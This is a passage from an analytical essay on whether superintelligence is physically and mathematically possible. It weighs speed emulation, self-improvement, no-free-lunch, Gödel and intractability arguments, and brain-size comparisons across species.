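His doubts about the third premise do bear on whether superintelligence is possible. He complains that nobody can define general intelligence except by pointing to people, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that can be maximised. Human intelligence might be a trade-off, he suggests, and a much smarter being might be crippled by despair or spend all its time in contemplation. His general point is sound, since improving one ability can damage another, but his examples are weaker. Despair would stop a machine from using its abilities, but would not show that they were impossible. A trade-off forced on the brain by its size or food supply need not constrain a machine.

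Several of his other objections are about power. He points out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. These are good reasons to doubt that the more intelligent side always gets its way. But Hawking was still smarter than his cat, so the examples don't count against the possibility of building something smarter than humans.

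### How much room does physics leave?

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best that physics and the task allow. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, have none, because an adult can already play perfectly. Nobody can measure headroom for intelligence as a whole, but we can compare brains and machines on some of the physical quantities that thinking depends on. The figures below for neurons, processors and signals are the ones Bostrom uses.

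| | Human brain | Electronic machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | A neuron fires up to about 200 times | A processor runs through about 2 billion clock cycles | 10 million |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres per second along an axon, a neuron's output fibre | Up to 300 million metres per second, the speed of light | 2.5 million |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 200 million watts for a large data centre | 10 million |

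The first row exaggerates the difference. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and they all work at once. A processor needs many clock cycles to imitate a small part of that activity.

Signal speed limits how large a mind can be if its parts must communicate quickly. If one part has to send a signal to another and receive a reply within ten milliseconds, the two can be at most 60 centimetres apart when signals travel through neurons at 120 metres per second, but up to 1,500 kilometres apart when they travel at the speed of light. A much larger brain made of neurons would therefore be slower, at least for thoughts that involve the whole brain, whereas a computer could grow far larger before it had the same delays.

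The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The first estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. It gives a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The second scales up from a part of the brain that existing programs can roughly imitate, such as the retina. He trusts this method less because the retina may not be typical of the brain. He only briefly discusses the fourth, which uses the brain's communication bandwidth.

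His third method gives an upper bound from the brain's energy supply. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith does not think the method is conclusive, but he finds arguments of this kind persuasive.

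He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21, which is 100 million times the bottom of his plausible range. He also warns that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts he spoke to may not be representative.

Even so, ten graphics processors of the time would supply Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. One such processor, the V100, performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. Ten would draw about 3,000 watts, 150 times as much as a brain. They might still lack the memory, and they would certainly lack the software, which Carlsmith stresses may be very hard to create.

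Physics allows machines to close that efficiency gap. Even if each operation had to erase 7,000 bits, an ideal machine could perform 10^18 operations per second on 20 watts, a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. We know much less about what a mind could do with the extra operations.

### A mind running a thousand times faster

Suppose someone emulates a human brain accurately and runs the emulation at 1,000 times normal speed. A year has about 8,766 hours, so the emulation lives through a subjective year in 8 hours and 46 minutes.

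Physics does not seem to rule this out. The fastest signals in the emulated brain would have to travel at the equivalent of 120 kilometres per second, 2,500 times slower than light. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the emulation would need 10^18 FLOP/s, about two and a half times the computing power of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion. At the top of his plausible range it would need 250 Fugakus, and at 10^21 FLOP/s per brain it would need 2.5 million. A faithful copy of a particular person might need more detail than any of these estimates allows for, and nobody has emulated a human brain at any speed.

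The emulation would gain most in work that is almost entirely thinking. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years, mostly alone, on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that he announced in 1993. That much thought would take the emulation less than three days. But Wiles also drew on methods that other mathematicians developed during those years. An emulation that started in 1986 would have had to discover those methods itself or wait years for others to develop them.

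The faster mind would gain much less wherever it had to wait. If a person took ten seconds to answer a question, it would wait almost three hours of its own time, and an email reply the next day would arrive after nearly three subjective years. A two-year drug trial would last 2,000 subjective years, because thinking faster doesn't make cells divide faster.

A rule from computing shows how much this matters. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses it to argue that bottlenecks would slow AI progress. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however fast the nine-tenths become. For a project in which thinking takes a share *f* of the time and becomes 1,000 times faster, the overall speed-up is

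1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/1000].

| Share of the project spent thinking | Overall speed-up | Time for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 1 year |
| 99% | 91 times | 40 days |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 4 days |

The shares are not fixed, however. A researcher with subjective centuries to prepare could choose experiments more carefully, learn more from each result, and have people run many experiments at once. Where the theory is already good, calculation can replace some experiments. Some experiments take a fixed amount of time, though, and none of this would shorten them.

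Cegłowski also argues that people need years of contact with the world before they can think well, and that a new AI would develop at human speed because it would have only humans to learn from. That might be a serious obstacle for an AI that learned everything by experience, but not for an emulation of an adult, who has already grown up. Another objection, which applies to both, is that intelligence belongs partly to a whole civilisation. He says Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries before they could make microchips again. A fast emulation would likewise depend on other people's factories and laboratories.

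A single fast emulation would also fall well short of humanity as a whole. In one year it could do a thousand researcher-years of thinking, but the world has several million researchers. It would take several thousand such emulations to match their hours of thought, even if nothing else counted.

### Self-improvement and diminishing returns

Some defenders expect AI to reach superintelligence through Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. The key assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, is that each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would rise a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

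Thorstad argues that gains usually diminish, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He also cites semiconductor research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that artificial researchers would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

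The best reply is that progress can continue despite diminishing returns if research effort grows fast enough. In Thorstad's hardware example, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and companies kept up that pace by spending much more on research. Self-improving AI would add to its own research effort, because better software lets the same computers do more research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the condition for a runaway process when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. The returns to research effort must exceed one, which means roughly that 10% more effort must make the software more than 10% more efficient.

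Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares past gains in AI software with the growth in the number of human researchers, and concludes that the returns probably exceed one. This conclusion applies to research that AI has fully taken over. For research as it is now, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI progress would speed up on its own if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, though they think it has been growing. They also warn that AI might get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting better at most other things, which would not produce a superintelligence.

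Cegłowski doubts that self-improvement could start at all. He argues that he cannot find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and operate on it to become a better neurosurgeon, and that an AI may be as interconnected as a brain. But an AI could train a successor, as human engineers do now, instead of operating on itself.

Superintelligence could still be possible even if self-improvement soon stopped producing gains. Thorstad says his reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion do not show that one is physically impossible, and that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only a little beyond what is known. Slow progress could also eventually produce superintelligence, if superintelligence is possible.

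### Faster or better: which step is weaker?

The step from human-level intelligence to faster intelligence is the stronger of the two. It depends on measurable quantities, such as signal speeds and energy use, that leave room for a thousandfold increase in speed. The main uncertainties are how much detail a brain emulation needs and whether anyone can build one, and neither looks like a limit set by the laws of nature.

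Speed also matters more than it might seem. An emulation of an average person could study chess for subjective centuries and still lose to the world champion. But suppose someone emulated the best chess player, lawyer and chemist, and the leading expert in every other field, and ran them as one system at 1,000 times normal speed. In almost any kind of intellectual work, this system would do far more in a year than any individual could. Although it would think only the kinds of thoughts that people can, it would have a good claim to be a superintelligence by the individual standard.

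The argument that a faster mind would also be qualitatively better is weaker. A dog's brain running 1,000 times faster would presumably never learn algebra, so speed does not guarantee new kinds of understanding. Engineers could also try changing an emulation, not only speeding it up. For example, people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once, and a digital mind might hold thousands. Nobody knows whether that would produce a vastly better thinker or only one that can keep more items in mind.

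A fast mind could spend subjective centuries looking for better designs, if any exist. The brain is unlikely to be the best thinker physics allows, because it has biological constraints and there is no known reason for a ceiling at the human level. Cegłowski writes that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and nobody can narrow that range by studying the brain alone.

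## Could mathematics, computation or the nature of intelligence rule it out?

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but a theorem or a law of nature could still rule out anything much more intelligent. Critics have proposed several such obstacles, and two questions help in judging them.

A limit that applies to every thinker, human or machine, rules out superintelligence only if people are already close to it. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, but many things on Earth still travel faster than people.

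The other question is whether the argument would also prove that humans are impossible. In 1934 the French entomologist Antoine Magnan reported that insects could not fly according to the laws of air resistance that engineers applied to aeroplanes. Insects do fly, so the calculation had to contain a false assumption. Any argument that no physical system can learn from experience or cope with surprises must also contain an error, because people do both.

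### Is intelligence a single scale?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He thinks intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AI to produce minds that differ from ours and are better at some things, but are not "above" ours.

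The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They describe general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. One model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give a very different figure. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities in some areas and blunders in others that few people would make.

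Which of two systems counts as more intelligent can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in judging people, while system B scores 50 and 60. If mathematics counts for three-quarters of the total, A scores higher overall, 75 to 52.5. If it counts for one-quarter, B scores higher, 57.5 to 45. But a system that scored 95 and 90 would rank above both whatever the weights.

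A superintelligence would be like this last system, far ahead in virtually every domain. We can compare performance one domain at a time without adding up the scores. Without a single scale, close cases are hard to judge and "twice as intelligent" is hard to interpret, but one mind can still be better than another at nearly everything.

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander defends the ordinary idea of intelligence by comparing it to strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and much else. These abilities usually go together, so one word can stand for all of them. We might not be able to say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, but that doesn't make "strength" meaningless.

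Intellectual abilities also tend to go together. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. A correlation of 1 would mean that either score exactly predicted the other, and 0 that they had no linear relationship. The correlation between the strength of a person's right and left grip is about the same, at 0.76. But someone can be exceptional at one intellectual task and less so at others. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high but probably lower than some professors at a local university would score.

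Abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests without having the other abilities that such scores suggest in a person. Alexander replies that GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at both verbal and mathematical tests, and that bigger networks with more training data tend to improve at many things together. This is true of language models, but a calculator can get better at arithmetic without getting better at anything else. Alexander's argument shows that "more intelligent" is a useful description when abilities rise together, but not that they must rise together.

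Kelly also objects that designers always face trade-offs. "You cannot optimize every dimension," he writes, comparing a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife that does many jobs but none of them very well. Trade-offs are unavoidable when size and materials are fixed. A penknife has room for only a few small tools, but a workshop can hold a full-sized version of each. A machine could likewise contain many specialised systems and another that decides which to use.

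Kelly also says that human-like thought at a practical speed would need human-like tissue, because very different computers can be equivalent in theory and still take very different amounts of time. But a superintelligence only has to do intellectual work better than people, not think as they do. Kelly's list of minds that might be superior to ours in some way begins with "a mind like a human mind, just faster in answering", which would be a speed superintelligence if it were fast enough.

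### The no-free-lunch theorems

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and that human intelligence is specialised for human life. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems. In the best-known version, David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, provided they never try the same solution twice.

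For example, suppose each day is either wet or dry, and a forecaster sees three days of weather and predicts the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day sequences. Any three days can be followed by either a wet day or a dry one, so every forecasting rule is right in exactly eight of the 16 sequences, even a rule that always predicts the opposite of the previous day's weather.

The theorems assume that all possible worlds count equally, and in most of those worlds the past is no guide to the future. Our world has patterns, such as seasons, grammar and gravity, and a learner that expects some kinds of pattern can do much better than one that expects none. If the theorems ruled out superintelligence, they would also show that Einstein could not predict anything better than chance, because they apply to every possible agent and set no limit at the human level.

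They do support Chollet's more modest point that no learner can be good at everything imaginable. But a superintelligence only needs to be good at the things people care about in the real world.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

If intelligence has no natural scale, someone could still try to construct one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, did so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula:

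Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
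- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. Simple environments count most because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

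The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. In one environment, the agent earns a reward each time it does the opposite of what it did last. An agent that remembers its last two actions can learn this, but a simpler one that remembers only the latest observation and action cannot, so the first scores higher. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it is useless in almost every environment except chess. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly. The formula is a definition rather than a practical test, because no computer could run AIXI and nobody can calculate K exactly.

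Its main weakness is that K depends on the "reference machine", in effect the programming language used to write the descriptions. The rules of chess take many lines in an ordinary language, but only one letter in a language with a one-letter command for chess, which gives chess a large weight.

Legg and Hutter answered that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, equal to the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But if that program is 100 bits long, an environment's weight can change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one.

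*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how heavily an agent's score can depend on the choice of weights. It describes an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. If the weights are chosen so that this environment counts for almost everything, AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores close to 0, and agents that start with a different action score close to 1. With another choice of weights, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also warns that, with a suitable reference machine, a single environment can determine an agent's score almost completely.

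Leike and Hutter call these contrived reference machines unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that even with a reasonable choice of machine, an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

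Legg and Hutter therefore showed that people can define a single scale, but not that there is one correct scale. Leike and Hutter also prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, which seems to threaten the domain-by-domain comparison. For any agent, they can construct an environment that rewards it forever if it acts in its usual way at one particular moment, and never rewards it if it does anything else.

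This theorem is probably the best mathematical support for Kelly's claim, but it doesn't stop us from calling one mind more intelligent than another. It correctly implies that Einstein was not better in every environment than a man who never gets out of bed, because some imaginable environment rewards staying in bed, yet we can still say that Einstein was more intelligent. Bostrom's definition avoids the theorem by covering only domains of interest, and it allows some exceptions even there.

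### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can equal the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument relies on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

A formal system is a set of axioms, together with rules a computer could follow to derive theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. The sentence is about numbers, but it amounts to "This system cannot prove this sentence." If the system proved the sentence, it would have proved a falsehood, and if it cannot prove the sentence, then the sentence is true.

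The argument against machines then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system, F, captures all the mathematical reasoning I can do.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G.
3. But I can see that G is true.
4. I can therefore do something that F cannot, so F does not capture all my reasoning after all.

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's proof shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can also prove this conditional statement. To conclude that G is true, I must also know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all my mathematical reasoning, so I would have to know that my own reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

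People don't know whether their own reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic on axioms he thought were obviously true. In 1902, while the second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction. Gödel also proved that a consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If people were consistent machines, they would therefore be as unable to prove their own consistency as they are now.

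Penrose replied that individual mathematicians make mistakes but correct them, and that the methods they trust after careful checking are sound. Those methods probably are mostly sound, but correcting some errors does not show that none are left, and a machine could also check and correct its work. A mathematician might also be a machine without knowing which one, because a full description of their reasoning could run to millions of pages and they might not recognise it as their own.

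In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that the mind can never solve. His theorems don't establish which is true.

Of all these arguments, only this one sets out to exempt humans, so it doesn't imply that human intelligence is impossible. But the exemption depends on our knowing that we are consistent, and we don't know that. People also have blind spots like the machine's. In reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley produced a sentence to the effect that Lucas could not consistently assert that same sentence. Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, and this does not make everyone else more intelligent than he is.

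Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a computer could fail to recognise its own Gödel sentence and still outdo every mathematician at the problems mathematicians work on. Chalmers's reply that an AI need not be an ordinary computer would also apply.

According to *Universal Intelligence*, better evidence for an uncomputable element in people would require proving an upper limit on Υ for all feasible machines and then showing that people score above it. Nobody has done either.

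### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, in which they claim to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with the problem's size that large cases can't be solved in practice. If every extra bit of input doubled the work, 100 extra bits would multiply it by about 10^30.

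They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. From these she has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves acceptably in new situations slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of behaviours that would count as human-like there, and B is the set of all behaviours. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours would pass, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as the size of the situation, *n*, grows, but not too quickly. This target is easy, which makes the result sound more impressive, because if she cannot meet it, she certainly cannot produce a convincing imitation of a person.

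The proof links her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem gives examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and asks which of two possibilities is true, with a guarantee that one of them is. Either some short, fast program always gets the answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that no fast method can solve this problem, on assumptions that most of his colleagues accept. If Ingenia had a fast method that could learn from any examples, she could run it on these. Finding a program that did noticeably better than a coin toss would show that the first possibility was true, and failing to find one would point to the second. Under Hirahara's assumptions, she therefore cannot have such a method.

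Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The argument starts with examples of human behaviour, but its proof lets the examples come from almost any source that a computer could imitate efficiently. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, but not that human behaviour is one of the sources that are too hard to learn from.

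Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and people rarely utter random strings of letters. The difficult sources may look quite different, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which programmers design so that nobody can work backwards from the output to the input. Guerzhoy compares overlooking this structure to calling one particular logic problem intractable because such problems are intractable in general. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is hard in general, but easy if each condition involves at most two variables.

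He also shows that the argument would rule out things computers can already do. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet, yet computers learned to do this in 2012. It would even show that a computer cannot learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

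Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can easily repair the proof. A repair would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. Convolutional neural networks work well on photographs partly because their design suits natural images, and some equally suitable design might exist for human behaviour.

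Another possible repair is to point out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, some of which may be impossible to learn from examples. But people have small working memories and usually write down the intermediate steps, which would make the learning easier. Guerzhoy claims that van Rooij and her colleagues have not proved human-like AI infeasible, but does not claim to have proved that it is feasible.

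If the theorem is read as a result about arbitrary data, it applies to every fast learner, including children, who pick up human-like behaviour within a few years. One could reasonably answer that evolution has prepared children's brains to learn from other people. If so, inductive bias is important, and no theorem prevents engineers from building a useful one into an AI system.

Even if the proof were sound, it would not rule out superintelligence in principle. It concerns how hard it is to find a program, not whether the program exists. It covers only learning from examples of behaviour, so it doesn't apply to brain emulation, and a superintelligence would not have to behave like a person.

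### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued since 2022, most recently in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They say that computers run algorithms, which carry out mathematical models, while the human mind is the product of a "complex system", the living person in a natural and social environment. Such systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and respond differently in different contexts. Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics can model them only partly and for limited purposes, so no computer can reproduce what such systems do.

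The technical part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many separate cases. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players rises by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the starting amount. But a player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50, the typical result, ends up with about half of one per cent of the original money. The average is high because a few players become immensely rich.

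Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning. The usual mathematical guarantees hold only if a system receives the same kind of data in use as in training. If the world keeps changing in new ways, good results in training do not guarantee good results later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life always changes in this way, so nobody can collect an adequate sample of it.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee disappears, but that does not make failure certain. People have no guarantee either. Someone who had studied travel patterns up to 2019 would have made poor predictions for 2020, with or without a computer. Non-ergodic processes can also be partly predictable. In the gamble, for example, we can predict that the typical gambler will be ruined. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system. But if real systems had no learnable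 regularities, people could not learn to predict them either.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. They also say that the human mind cannot create mathematics that fully models complex systems. So people manage without a full model, and it is unclear why a machine would need one. A superintelligence would need only better partial models than ours, or better ways of acting on them.

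One possible answer is that a brain is itself a complex system, rather than something that runs a model of one. That may be an important difference from present-day computers. But brains evolved without any mathematics, and engineers also build things that they cannot fully model. If digital computers turned out to be the wrong material, people could try artificial neurons or living tissue. The argument would then rule out only one way to build a superintelligence.

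Defenders of AI often reply with the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Since a brain is a finite physical system, a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

- The principle is a conjecture, not a theorem.
- A simulation would need the exact laws and starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure.
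- A perfect simulation of one brain would still not predict the changing world around it.

The first objection is correct. The second matters only if an emulation has to copy every particle. In his estimates, Carlsmith assumes that it doesn't, because much of what particles do in a brain probably makes no difference to its thinking. The third sets too high a standard, because a simulated person would only have to respond to the world as well as a real person does, not predict it.

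Another common reply does fail for the reasons they give. It relies on a well-known theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as one likes. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists for such a function, but not that training will find it or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function of this kind.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody will ever obtain the models needed to simulate a brain. They accept that such a simulation is compatible with their view in principle, and they do not claim that the mind is non-physical. They call the obstacle a mathematical impossibility, but their claim is about what people can build. They also predict that machines will fail on sequences of words or symbols that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since language models handle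 long requests, almost all of which are sequences that nobody has written before. They may mean a deeper kind of novelty, but to make that prediction testable they would have to specify how new a sequence must be.

### What no amount of thinking can find out

Some limits on knowledge apply to everyone, however intelligent. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until they spoil the forecast. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 100%. Starting from measurements with an error of 0.1%, this takes about ten doublings, or 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add only another 20 days. But *Universal Intelligence* notes that chaotic systems are still computable, and nothing suggests that human forecasters have reached the limit. Since the 1980s, better instruments, faster computers and better methods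 have extended useful weather forecasts by roughly a day per decade.

Missing information is a more common obstacle. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that more intelligence is all we need to solve our problems. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the answer requires new experiments.

A medical example shows what this limit does and doesn't do. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues gave 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard a problem about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test for it wrongly gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease, if we know nothing else about them? Assuming the test never misses a case, the answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones. Only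 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common reply was 95%.

With the same facts, a superintelligence could not do better than 2%. To learn more, it would have to order another test. A second, independent positive test would raise the probability to about 29%, and a third would raise it to 89%. The facts limit what anyone can conclude, but trained people can still fall well short of that limit, as most of the doctors and students did when they failed to reach the first 2%.

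Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, builds a whole argument on limits of this kind. He wants to know how far an AI could improve its own intelligence by modifying itself. He concentrates on prediction, since it is part of so many other skills, and models the AI as an agent that uses Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the agent's "prior", the probability it gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data overall. P(H|D) is the probability the agent should give to the hypothesis after seeing the data. In the medical example, P(H) is one in 1,000 and P(H|D) is 2%.

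Benthall identifies four things that the agent could try to improve. The last column of the table compares people with his limits.

| What the agent could improve | Limit in Benthall's model | Are people at the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | It cannot do better than a perfect calculation | No, as the Harvard answers show |
| Speed | The maximum speed of its hardware | Electronic hardware can be much faster than neurons |
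| Prior beliefs | It cannot improve them intelligently without data | Nobody knows how good ours are |
| Data | None, but it has to get data from the outside world | No, since nobody can read more than a tiny part of what is already published |

He concludes that an AI could not become vastly better at prediction just by rewriting its own code, and would need faster hardware and better data. If these became harder to get as the AI became more intelligent, its intelligence might grow steadily instead of explosively. He calls this "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, and thinks that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data.

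The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts self-improvement for a different reason. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes him observing that nobody with an IQ of 130 or 160 has raised another person's from 70 to 100. But people have raised others' intelligence by smaller amounts. Alexander gives the example of iodine supplements, which have raised average IQ by a few points in whole populations by preventing a deficiency that harms the developing brain.

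Benthall's model covers only self-modification, and human engineers could supply the hardware and data, as they do now. His limits apply to people as much as to machines, and at least three of the four would still allow a machine to outperform us.

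## Does nature already contain anything smarter than a single human?

A natural mind far above the human level would prove that superintelligence is possible, without any argument about theorems or trade-offs. People have suggested whales, prodigies, companies, markets and alien civilisations as examples. Others point to human genes, which could combine to produce someone smarter than anyone so far.

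### Other species

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and some whales' brains weigh four to six times as much. To count a brain's cells, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her laboratory turn the tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples and scale up the result. Such counts give an average of 86 billion neurons for the human brain. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she predicts 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, based on the pattern in other primates.

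Brains of the same size can hold very different numbers of neurons. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, but among primates it is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent with a human-sized brain would have about 12 billion neurons. The human brain has as many neurons as we would expect in a primate brain of its size, so Herculano-Houzel calls it a scaled-up primate brain.

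If Herculano-Houzel is right, the human brain evolved from an ape brain largely by adding more neurons of the same kind. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* describes how this could happen without any new design. Changes to a few genes that regulate growth could keep the brain growing at its fast foetal rate into early infancy. Food may have been the main obstacle. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion more that we have than an orangutan-sized ancestor need about 360. Herculano-Houzel doubts that apes could find that much extra energy on a raw diet, and suggests that cooking made it available.

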